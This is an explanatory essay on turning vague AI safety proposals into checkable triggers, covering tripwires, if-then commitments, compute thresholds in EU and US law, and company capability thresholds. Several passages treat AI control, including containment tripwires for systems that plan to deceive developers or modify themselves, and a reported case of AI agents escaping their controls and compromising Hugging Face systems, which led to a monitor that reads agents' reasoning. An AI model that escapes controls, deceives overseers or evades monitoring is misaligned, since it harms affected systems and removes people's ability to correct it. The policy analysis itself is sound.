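# Turning Informal AI Safety Proposals into Checkable Criteria

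## The parts of a checkable commitment

Proposals for making artificial intelligence safe tend to start out vague. For example, they may say that developers should stop if a model becomes dangerous, that governments should slow the field down as it nears superintelligence (AI that outdoes people at nearly everything), or that models should be honest. Such proposals win wide agreement partly because they are vague. Two people can both agree that developers should stop if a model becomes dangerous, but disagree about which models are dangerous. *Operationalization* means replacing a loosely stated idea with an observable measure and a rule for interpreting it. AI companies have attempted this since late 2023 in safety frameworks, which are published policies that link what a model can do to the safeguards it needs. Legislators attempt it in statutes, and researchers in their own agendas.

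### From a loose sentence to a commitment

A company that sincerely wanted to obey the rule "stop if AI gets too dangerous" would have to know which danger the rule is about. A terrorist with a new pathogen, a model that copies itself out of the company's computers and a wave of unemployment are all dangers, and each calls for different evidence. The rule doesn't specify one, so it lacks a *feared outcome*. The company also needs an *indicator*, something it can measure as a proxy for the outcome before it happens, such as a test score or the amount of computation used in training. Finally, it needs a *cut-off*, the value of the indicator at which "too dangerous" begins. The indicator and cut-off together make a *trigger*, the observable event that requires a response.

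A commitment has to state who will take the measurement and when. If a company tests an early version of a model and then spends three months improving it, it hasn't tested the version it will sell. The *required response* has to specify whether "stop" means ending the training run, withdrawing a product or postponing a launch. It also needs a *deadline*, because without one a company could keep putting off the response without breaking its promise.

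A commitment to stop work also needs a *release condition*, which is what someone must show before work resumes. Without one, the pause lasts either for ever or until the company loses patience. The last missing part is a *rule for amendment*, which sets out who may change any part of the commitment and with what notice. This rule matters because AI changes fast enough that somebody will want to rewrite almost any commitment within a year or two, and they are likely to want it most when the commitment starts to cost money.

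### Two meanings of "tripwire"

Writers on AI safety often call a trigger of this kind a tripwire, a word that has had two meanings. The older one comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 13*, a guide for an online reading group, summarises it as testing a system without its knowledge and shutting it down if it crosses some boundary. Bostrom's tripwires could monitor behaviour, ability or content. A false internet port wired to a shutdown switch would detect a system trying to get online. Frequent automated tests of skill would detect one improving faster than expected. A monitor on its internal processes might detect a change in its goals. Bostrom also gave a warning that applies to every trigger since. Even a tripwire that works perfectly makes nobody safer if impatient managers switch the system back on with only a token change or none.

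*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) describes tripwires as monitors that shut down a running AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human breadth) when they detect an anomaly. The paper separates semantic tripwires, which would detect a plan to deceive the developers, from technical ones, which would detect that the system had modified itself. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) identifies the difficulty with all such proposals, which is that someone must explicitly specify the condition the agent must not violate. "Planning to deceive," for example, is hard to define as a condition that a monitor could evaluate.

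In 2024 Holden Karnofsky used "tripwire" differently in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. His tripwire is a capability that a future model might have and that would make stronger safeguards necessary. Bostrom's skill tests were similar, since they were also meant to slow a project down as a system neared a danger zone. But Bostrom's tripwire is a device that is attached to one running system and acts by itself, whereas Karnofsky's is a threshold in a policy document. For it to work, people have to run tests, argue about the results, decide that the model has reached the threshold, and then do what they promised. Most of the trouble with capability tripwires arises because they don't go off automatically, even though the name suggests they do.

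Both senses remain in use. Weeks after Karnofsky's second paper on tripwires, plex and Dakara, in *Tripwire*, an entry on a forum for alignment researchers, still defined the term as a mechanism that detects misalignment and shuts the system down automatically. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) also uses it that way, and proposes building an AI that wants to be shut down and ensuring that any dangerous ability would let it reach the off switch. Something close to Bostrom's idea is also used in practice. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI rebuilt its response system after AI agents escaped their intended controls and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to apparent danger, and the staff must pause the activity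 unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This arrangement has a measurer, a response, a deadline and a default that favours stopping, but its cut-off is the monitor's opinion of what looks dangerous.

### Karnofsky's if-then commitment, part by part

Karnofsky's tripwires are part of an *if-then commitment*, under which a developer must have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and will delay release or further development if necessary to get them there. Karnofsky presents the main advantage as letting people support the same commitment without agreeing on when X will arrive. Someone who expects X next year can support it because it would require safeguards then, and so can someone who expects X never to arrive, because they would be agreeing to little more than some testing.

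*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives five criteria for choosing tripwire capabilities. The capability should fit a plausible account of how harm would occur. Adequate safeguards should be hard to build, because a developer can put easy ones in place immediately, without a tripwire. Without the safeguards, there should be a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. The capability should be described precisely enough to guide the design of tests. Finally, it should be one that might emerge fairly soon.

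The damage criterion accounts for how society would react. AI that helped with large-scale fraud might not qualify, since early losses would push banks to improve detection before total losses grew too large. "Nontrivial" and "substantial" have no numbers attached, though, and Karnofsky accepts that judgments about likelihood and tolerance for risk will heavily influence what developers commit to. (He also discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies whose policies he discusses.) Four of the five criteria concern which risks merit a tripwire, and only the one about tests concerns whether anyone could tell that a model had reached it.

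For that purpose, Karnofsky proposes *limit evals*, the hardest relevant tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. In one example, a model would have to guide an amateur from start to finish through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous capability, but there would be no practical way left to find out. He argues that the developer should then act as if there is a strong possibility that the model has it.

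The primer works through one commitment in detail. The feared outcome is that a chatbot could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, so that far more people could make one. The tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious actor interactively until that actor has "a substantial chance" of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky's notes describe an actor who would probably have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. A substantial chance might be anything above 10 percent. He leaves open what counts as catastrophic but offers the Covid-19 pandemic, with an estimated 7–13 million excess deaths, as a point of reference. He qualifies all the figures with "perhaps" or "for instance", so a company that adopted the text would still have to pick its own.

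The ideal indicator would be an experiment in which researchers told capable novices to build and release a weapon, gave half of them the model, and compared the two groups. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky describes feasible alternatives, each cheaper than the last but weaker as evidence. Volunteers could attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless pathogen. A human expert could play the part of the model over a chat channel, which would show where novices most need help and supply transcripts for quick automated tests. The cheapest option, and the most common when he wrote, is to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. This is a *rule-out test*: a model that does badly would probably be a poor weapons adviser, but doing well doesn't show that it would be a good one.

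Because the tests are easier than the task that people fear, the cut-off can be set below the capability itself. Karnofsky calls this gap a buffer and would require safeguards when tests suggest that the capability is near, though he does not specify how near. The commitment itself does not specify a tester or a schedule. Karnofsky does want testers who are skilled at drawing out a model's best performance, and he mentions boards of directors and outside auditors as checks on the company. He expects lasting success to depend on qualified auditors and on regulation.

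The required response is more definite. A developer may deploy the model only where a determined actor would reliably fail to get the advice from it. The developer may store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safety training. To check the deployment safeguards, a red team (people whose job is to break protections) tries to elicit the forbidden advice and approves the safeguards only if the attempt fails. For storage, Karnofsky points to guidelines from RAND, a research institute, on the security needed against different kinds of thief.

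A developer that cannot meet both conditions must neither deploy nor keep the model until it can. This clause sets the deadline, because the safeguards must be ready when the capability arrives. Karnofsky notes that this probably means pausing development at the warning signs. The clause also sets the release condition, because the pause ends when the safeguards suffice. Whether attempts "reliably fail" or harm is "highly unlikely" remains a matter of judgment, and the company that wants to resume makes that judgment unless someone else has authority over the decision.

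On amendment, Karnofsky says that early voluntary commitments can include an escape clause, which would let a developer stop complying if a rival outside the commitment came close to building a more capable model. The clause openly allows for competition, but it makes the whole commitment depend on one company's opinion of another's unreleased work, which outsiders would struggle to check.

### The clairvoyant test and construct validity

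Decision analysts, who help organisations reason about choices under uncertainty, have a quick way to find undefined words. Howard (1988), in *Decision Analysis*, recommends a clarity test that "makes sure we know what we are talking about". The test uses an imaginary clairvoyant who can see every future newspaper and instrument reading but has no judgment. An event is well defined if the clairvoyant could say whether it happened without asking what you meant. "AI gets too dangerous" fails. "A model scores above 60 on this test before 1 July" passes if someone has specified the test, the model version and the number of attempts.

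Making a question precise enough for the clairvoyant to answer can change its meaning. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes instructions to an AI agent for turning vague questions into ones that forecasters can answer. One example replaces whether China and Taiwan will go to war before 2027 with whether either will fire more than 10 missiles at the other within 24 hours before 2025. Under the new wording, a naval blockade would no longer count as war, a single barrage followed by a ceasefire would, and the deadline is two years earlier. The instructions also warn against questions that depend on a report that may never appear. Any commitment that refers to a standard nobody has yet written risks the same problem.

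Karnofsky's tripwire has a subtler problem. Even if a company specified every number in his notes, the clairvoyant might still be unable to tell whether a model had crossed the tripwire. The capability concerns what novices *would* manage with the model's help, and in the actual future nobody runs the experiment to find out. The clairvoyant sees test results, thefts and attacks, but not the capability itself. A company can solve this only by letting the result of a specified test stand for the capability, and the tripwire then depends on how well that test measures what novices could do.

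Psychologists have the same difficulty with intelligence and anxiety, which they cannot observe directly either. They use the term *construct validity* for how well a measure tracks the concept, or construct, that it stands for. A vocabulary quiz has poor construct validity as a measure of intelligence if it mostly picks out people who went to expensive schools. A clear trigger can likewise track the wrong thing. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, an AI model may seem to lack an ability because the testers prompted it badly or gave it too few tools, and it may seem to have one because it memorised similar problems during training. Even a limit eval is an imperfect measure because, as Karnofsky says, passing tests in a controlled setting differs from raising real risks in the world.

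### False alarms and missed alarms

An imperfect indicator makes two kinds of mistake, and moving the cut-off reduces one kind but increases the other. As an invented example, suppose that developers build 100 models, of which 10 could help a novice make a weapon and 90 could not. Each model takes a test scored out of 100, and the question is whether to require safeguards at a score of 60 or at 40.

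| Cut-off | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged | Harmless models passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8 | 2 | 9 | 81 |
| 40 | 10 | 0 | 27 | 63 |

At 60 the trigger misses two dangerous models, and 9 of its 17 alarms are false. At 40 it misses none, and 27 of its 37 alarms are false. Karnofsky's buffer amounts to choosing the lower threshold. Whether that is wise depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and who bears it. If a missed alarm could mean a pandemic and a false one means a late product, the public is better off with the 18 extra false alarms, but the companies whose harmless models are held back while a competitor's go on sale are worse off.

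False alarms make up a larger share of all alarms when dangerous models are rarer. If only one model in 100 is dangerous, and the cut-off of 60 and the error rates stay the same, the test will flag about 10 of the 99 harmless models and have an 80 percent chance of flagging the dangerous one. More than nine alarms in ten will then be false. This is roughly what to expect in the years when a dangerous ability is only beginning to appear, and a company that has had nine false alarms may not take the tenth very seriously.

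### Rules and standards

Lawyers describe the choice between a sharp trigger and a vague one as a choice between rules and standards. "Keep milk below 5 °C" is a rule, and "store food safely" is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis of the choice, distinguishes them by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a standard gets much of its content afterwards, when an adjudicator decides whether someone's conduct was acceptable.

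Rules typically take more work to create, because someone has to find out in advance what temperature is safe. Standards take more work to use, both for people deciding how to behave and for the adjudicator who later applies them. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can easily work out what it means for their own plans. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how precise it is. A rule fixed in advance can be crude, and a court can develop a standard into very fine distinctions. Crude rules catch some harmless conduct and let some harmful conduct through, which lawyers call overinclusiveness and underinclusiveness and which correspond to the false alarms and missed alarms in the table.

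Kaplow's analysis doesn't clearly favour either rules or standards for AI. Lawmakers work out what a rule requires once, whereas everyone has to work out what a standard requires each time it comes up, so rules are more worthwhile when cases are many and alike. The most capable models are few and differ from one another, which favours standards. But an adjudicator who applies a standard after a catastrophe is too late to prevent it. And in a voluntary framework the only adjudicator may be the developer, which also knows far better than outsiders what compliance would cost.

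Karnofsky objected that phrases in the first company frameworks, such as "meaningfully improved assistance", leave a great deal of room for interpretation. The vagueness did little harm while models failed even easy tests, because a model that cannot answer textbook questions is far from the threshold on almost any interpretation. Once models pass the easy tests, whether they have crossed the threshold depends on how the phrase is interpreted. A standard that caused no disputes for years can therefore become contentious within a single model generation, even though its wording is unchanged.

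### Three questions for any trigger

Most problems with a safety commitment can be found by asking three questions: Could an outsider check it? Is it triggered when the feared event happens? Does triggering it require any action?

The outsider is someone who does not work at the company and has no stake in the answer. A commitment must pass the clairvoyant test, but that is not enough, because the clairvoyant can read private company logs that the outsider cannot see. The outsider needs a published measurement, a right of access, or enough detail to repeat the company's test.

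Whether the trigger fires at the right time depends on its construct validity and on where the cut-off is set. False alarms and missed alarms both count as errors. For the worst outcomes, any assessment of timing is provisional, since nobody has yet seen an AI-assisted pandemic and learned whether the trigger gave warning. In practice, one can instead check whether the trigger fired when the best independent evidence indicated that the ability or the danger had arrived.

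The question about consequences goes back to Bostrom's impatient managers. A trigger that obliges a company to pause has consequences, but a company can meet an obligation to "consider further measures" just by discussing them.

A criterion succeeds if the answer to all three questions is yes, and fails otherwise. Identifying which answer was no is useful because each failure has a different remedy. A trigger that nobody can check needs access or publication, one that fires at the wrong time needs a better indicator, and one that leads to nothing needs firmer wording.

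*Meaning shift* is a change in what a commitment requires, caused by choosing or revising its indicator, cut-off or wording. It can be detected by applying both versions to the same event. The meaning has shifted if the event would trigger the original but not the new version, or if it would trigger both but the new version requires less. A shift can also make a commitment stricter, and some shifts are improvements, as when a better test shows that the old cut-off caught only harmless models. A criterion whose meaning has shifted can still pass the three questions, because they concern only its current version. For example, "Stop if AI gets too dangerous" might become "publish a risk report within 30 days of any model scoring above 60". An outsider could check the new version, the score might track the danger well, and publishing the report would be a real duty, but the company would no longer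 have to stop.

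## Training compute as a trigger

Lawmakers who wanted a trigger for rules on the most powerful AI models have mostly chosen *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Someone who knew every detail of a model's training could easily say whether it took more than 10^25 FLOP, once someone had decided which operations count.

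### Why lawmakers chose it

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates "general-purpose" models and puts heavier duties on those that pose "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain why the Commission, which enforces these rules, uses compute to decide which models are general-purpose. Models vary too much to list precisely which abilities qualify. Compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission also calls compute an imperfect proxy.

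A compute threshold can also be applied before training begins, because developers have to budget for computation in advance, while a test score requires a trained model. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) add in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, that outsiders can check a compute figure against a company's chips without seeing how the model works. The cost of compute also means that a threshold mostly exempts small developers. Erben, Negele and colleagues estimate that 10^25 operations cost roughly $7 million.

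A compute trigger makes sense only if compute is related to ability. The evidence that it is comes from scaling laws, which are regularities in how models improve as they grow. Among the 231 language models that Erben and colleagues plot, those trained with more compute predict unseen text better. Compute also predicts average performance over many tasks reasonably well, but it is unreliable for any single task, such as advising on a pathogen.

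### Counting the operations

For most large language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), and D is the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

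Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is 380 times the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model and nearly four times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, but 38 percent of the 10^26 threshold in American laws. Meta would have reached the American threshold by training the same model on about 41 trillion tokens.

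A second method estimates compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, a small language model took 370,000 chip-hours on chips capable of 989 trillion operations a second. At half speed, that is about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. The Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30 percent. That margin doesn't change which side of the European threshold Llama is on, but a model estimated at 9 × 10^24 operations could be on either side.

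### The lines in law

| Law | Cut-off | Main consequence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Above 10^23, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | Documentation and copyright duties | Commission guidance, not binding |
| EU AI Act, modified models | Modification uses more than a third of the original model's compute | The modifier takes on a provider's duties | Commission guidance, not binding |
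| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Above 10^25 | Notification, testing, risk reduction and security | In force, with fines since 2 August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Above 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Above 10^26 and more than $100 million in training compute | Safety plan, audits and liability | Vetoed in September 2024 |
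| California SB 53 | Above 10^26, with further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety information | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 and $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Crossing the European compute threshold creates a presumption of systemic risk, which the developer may try to rebut. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. In the same notice, it may argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof. Benchmark results showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced models are a good argument, but safeguards are not, because in the Commission's view a well-guarded model still poses the risk that the safeguards are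 meant to reduce. The developer's duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The consultation draft suggested 10^22 as the lower European threshold, the one for general-purpose models, according to a comparison in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised this tenfold after concluding that the smaller models in its sample were academic research projects and unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the research group Epoch AI counted at least 201 models above even the higher threshold, and possibly 126 more.

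The one-third rule for modified models is far harder to meet. Anyone adapting Llama 3.1 405B would need to use about 1.3 × 10^25 operations to become the provider of a new model, which is more than the Act's threshold for systemic risk. A modifier who cannot determine or estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced 10^26 operations as a reporting threshold. It also required companies to report any cluster of chips capable of 10^20 operations a second, enough to reach 10^26 in under 12 days at full speed. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office, but the states kept the threshold. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and any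 later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

SB 53 has two tiers. Every developer that crosses the compute threshold has some duties, but only those that also earned more than $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates' revenue, must publish a safety framework. New York's legislature first passed a test based on compute spending, then adopted California's revenue figure in later amendments. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law that also takes effect at the start of 2027, requires annual independent audits only of large frontier developers. A revenue test identifies companies that can afford to comply, but it does not measure anything about the model. A well-funded start-up with nothing yet on sale could train the world's most capable model and remain in California's lighter tier.

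### The dispute over SB 1047

California had first considered a stricter bill, SB 1047. As Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model expected to perform about as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The second criterion was an attempt to tie coverage to ability. As methods improved, it would also have covered more and cheaper models every year, and small developers objected that they might eventually fall under a law written for much larger companies.

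Wiener replaced the clause with a minimum training cost of $100 million, which reassured small developers but narrowed the bill's coverage. At the rate Erben and colleagues give, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so the cost minimum was already the stricter of the two tests. They also report that computation gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.35 a year. After three years, $100 million would buy about 3.5 × 10^26 operations, so models trained with well over 10^26 operations would have been exempt because they cost less than the minimum.

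Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Supporters replied that the threshold only determined who had to have a safety plan. Weeks after the veto, the newsletter Transformer defended this approach, arguing that governments should make companies write and keep safety commitments without yet dictating what those should be.

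A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold in its definition of a frontier model. His earlier objection still applied, since the new law also misses small specialised models. But SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and report information, and he praised it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. A crude threshold seems to have been tolerable once it triggered lighter obligations.

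### How the number drifts from the worry

The measure could fail if a developer trained every model with 8 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold, and improved the models by every other means.

Its first gains come from better algorithms and cleaner data. If these halve the compute needed for a given level of ability each year, then after two years its model will match one that would originally have taken 3.2 × 10^25. The halving rate is hypothetical, but Erben and colleagues report that the compute needed for a given level of ability does steadily fall, and in 2025 they gave DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models as the latest example. How fast it falls is much less certain, because the experiments needed to measure this on the largest models are prohibitively expensive. Breakthroughs also tend to come suddenly, so a regulator can't simply lower the threshold by a fixed amount each year.

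Next, the developer lets the model reason for longer before it answers. The user pays for the extra operations, and the training total does not change. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes particularly large gains from this technique on complex problems in mathematics, software and science. Erben and colleagues regard it as outside the scope of a threshold for developers, since it happens after they have released the model. That boundary is sensible for accounting, but it means that a single training figure covers a range of abilities, depending on how much the user spends.

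Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever worked, adds to total training compute, but it can improve a model's abilities by much more than its share of that compute suggests. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek spent about 20 percent of R1's training compute on this later stage. They warn that compute thresholds would stop working altogether if developers began to reuse old base models and improve them with little extra compute. They saw no sign of this in October 2025. Four months later, Bengio and colleagues reported that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, although larger initial runs still help. The warning therefore looks more serious now, but it hasn't come true.

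Distillation, or training a small model on a larger one's outputs, is a bigger gap. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, one trillion of which came from a private model with 400 billion parameters. Training the small model takes about 7 × 10^23 operations, and generating the trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10^23 more. The total of 1.5 × 10^24 is well under the European threshold, even if the larger model took 10^26 operations to train, because the Commission's guidelines explicitly exclude the larger model's training from the count. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 did cover models distilled from a frontier model, if the compute for them cost more than $5 million.

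That exclusion is one of several open to dispute. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to a model's abilities. If a developer generates 100 private examples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It need not count compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can download, or compute spent on safety tests, failed experiments or auxiliary models that score the main model's answers. Each exclusion is defensible, but whether a developer near the threshold crosses it could depend on whether it published its synthetic data. Erben and colleagues expect any definition to encourage designs that comply technically while defeating its purpose. They also advise against excluding specific techniques, because records of how busy each chip was don't show which technique it was running, which makes such exclusions hard to apply.

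### Whether to raise the line or lower it

People agree that a fixed compute threshold goes out of date, but disagree about whether to raise or lower it. If the concern is a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a weapon, the threshold should fall, because smaller and smaller training runs will reach that level. If the concern is the unexamined abilities of the newest models, the threshold should rise, because the compute used to train notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024.

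The second worry arises from the AI Act itself, which defines the abilities that create systemic risk as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Commission accepts that this level will change, but the Act represents it with a fixed number. Erben and colleagues feared that hundreds of models might exceed 10^25 by 2026. They recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, so that it covers the 10 to 20 most advanced models and the regulator has time to examine them thoroughly. If training compute keeps growing at the same rate, though, the tenfold increase would keep pace for only about a year and a half.

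There is also political pressure for a higher threshold. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to relieve their own companies, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who favoured a revision. In April 2026, his *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that the Commission had still not committed to a revision, and that tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months. The Act requires the Commission to amend the figure "when necessary" but does not specify who decides when that is. The text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25.

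### Compute as a filter

In the best defence of compute thresholds, *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) concede most of these complaints. They argue that compute should be an initial filter that selects models for closer examination, which then determines what safeguards the models need. False alarms are acceptable in a filter if they are easy to correct, and a rough measure is acceptable if a better one follows.

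*Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes that every model above some compute threshold undergo independent testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release if the tests showed unacceptable risk. Compute would determine which models are tested but would not count toward the result. The essay gives no figure for the threshold.

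The AI Act comes close to using training compute as a filter. Its systemic-risk duties begin with evaluation, developers can rebut the presumption that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk, and regulators can designate a dangerous model below it. The revoked executive order also used compute as a filter, since developers above its threshold mainly had to send the government information. SB 53 uses compute to select who must disclose, but it has no way to exempt a harmless model above the threshold or add a dangerous one below it.

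That difference matters for the main objection to compute thresholds. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the link between compute and ability is increasingly unpredictable, with small models often beating larger ones, and that nobody had scientifically justified 10^25 or 10^26 as thresholds. Erben and colleagues reply that the European threshold doesn't need to catch small models because the Commission can designate them. The reply is sound, but it works only if officials notice the model in time, and it doesn't help in California. Erben and colleagues largely agree with Hooker that the numbers lack a scientific justification, and offer their count of the top 10 to 20 models as a better reason for choosing a threshold.

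A filter must also be hard to cheat. Erben and colleagues would have developers report both the formula estimate and the hardware estimate, and would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of false reporting. Cloud companies hold records that could confirm the figures, but about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe. Regulators could also investigate any model that performs suspiciously well for its declared compute, though an honest developer with a better algorithm would look much the same as one who had under-reported.

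An alternative to a compute threshold is to filter models by test scores. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining benchmarks into a single score, comparing it with a reference model's score, and updating the method every six months. This would catch a distilled model that a compute threshold misses. But the score is available only after training, and a developer could make its model underperform on purpose, so the proposal includes countermeasures. Compute can be known earlier and is harder to fake, so the two measures work better together. Compute works well for selecting the few largest new models before anyone has used them, provided that someone keeps updating the threshold and has the power to add the models it misses.

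### Compute as a measure of danger

Training compute is a poor direct measure of danger. The Commission's examples include models for chess, weather forecasting and image sharpening, each trained with 10^24 operations. That is ten times its threshold for general-purpose models, but it doesn't consider any of these models general-purpose if it can do only that one task.

The same weakness appears over time with Llama 3.1 405B. When it was released in 2024, it was among the strongest downloadable models, and one could argue that it matched the most advanced models. By the end of 2026 it is far behind them. The AI Act still presumes that its abilities match theirs because its training compute is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while a much more capable model distilled with a twentieth of that compute falls below the threshold.

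## Capability thresholds for biological and cyber misuse

A *capability threshold* is a level of AI ability at which a developer must apply stronger safeguards. It relates more directly to the harms people fear than a compute total does, but it is much harder to measure. The developer has to work out who might do harm and what stops them now, then describe the ability that would remove that obstacle. It must break that ability into tasks it can safely test, decide which scores would be worrying, and ask experts what the scores mean before it can decide which safeguards to apply. Developers have gone furthest with this for biological weapons, while Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks.

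### How three developers word their thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of 8 July 2026) has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (revised September 2025) has a single misuse level in each field. The table paraphrases all three.

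| Developer | Known biological weapons | Novel biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophe | Lets a well-resourced team do without the world-leading specialist it would otherwise have to recruit | None |
| OpenAI | High: gives novices meaningful help with known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering of a new or regulated one without people | High: automates whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws. Critical: does this for many hardened critical systems, or invents and runs new kinds of attack |
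| Google DeepMind | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add severe expected harm | No separate level | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm |

The words "significantly", "meaningful" and "reasonably" leave the room for interpretation that Karnofsky complained about. Anthropic's wording for novel weapons leaves less, because Anthropic explains its terms in footnotes. According to these, a well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and people with recent PhDs from top programmes. The specialists it would otherwise need number perhaps in the hundreds worldwide, and the weapon must be able to cause harm comparable to Covid-19 or worse.

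The companies also commit to different responses when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI requires safeguards before release at its High level, and at Critical it promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic promises to keep at least its existing protections for known weapons and to extend them to more uses for novel ones. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that these promises hold whatever competitors do. Anthropic recommends stronger measures, such as security against well-resourced thieves, for the whole industry but does not commit to adopting them alone.

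### Ability and added harm

OpenAI's cyber thresholds are based on what a model can do. Its High threshold for biology is based on how much help a model gives beyond the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's thresholds are based on how much harm a model's added help would cause. A model can therefore meet a threshold for ability without meeting one for added harm.

Suppose 1,000 novices attempt a safe laboratory task that stands in for making a weapon. In this hypothetical, 20 succeed with the tools of 2021, 120 with AI models that anyone can already download, and 150 with a new model. The new model gives a novice a 15 percent chance of success, which is above the 10 percent that Karnofsky suggested might count as substantial. It adds 13 percentage points to what novices could do in 2021, but only three points to what they can do today, which a company could reasonably call insignificant.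 If safeguards also turned away nine in ten malicious users, and those users went back to the downloadable models, the new model would add three successes per 1,000 attempts instead of 30.

Comparing a model with today's alternatives gives the better estimate of what its release changes. But this comparison is a poor trigger, because each dangerous model already available makes the next one appear to add less risk. A series of models could raise novices' success rate from 2 percent to 50 percent without any one of them adding much. OpenAI avoids this problem by comparing with a 2021 baseline, and Anthropic, for novel weapons, by comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

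Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons has also changed in meaning. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) set it at the ability to "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, to get weapons far more destructive than Covid-19. Anthropic added the wording about replacing world-leading specialists on 26 May. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic described the change as a clarification, not a substantive revision. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that the new version considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce expertise and ignores other ways it might help.

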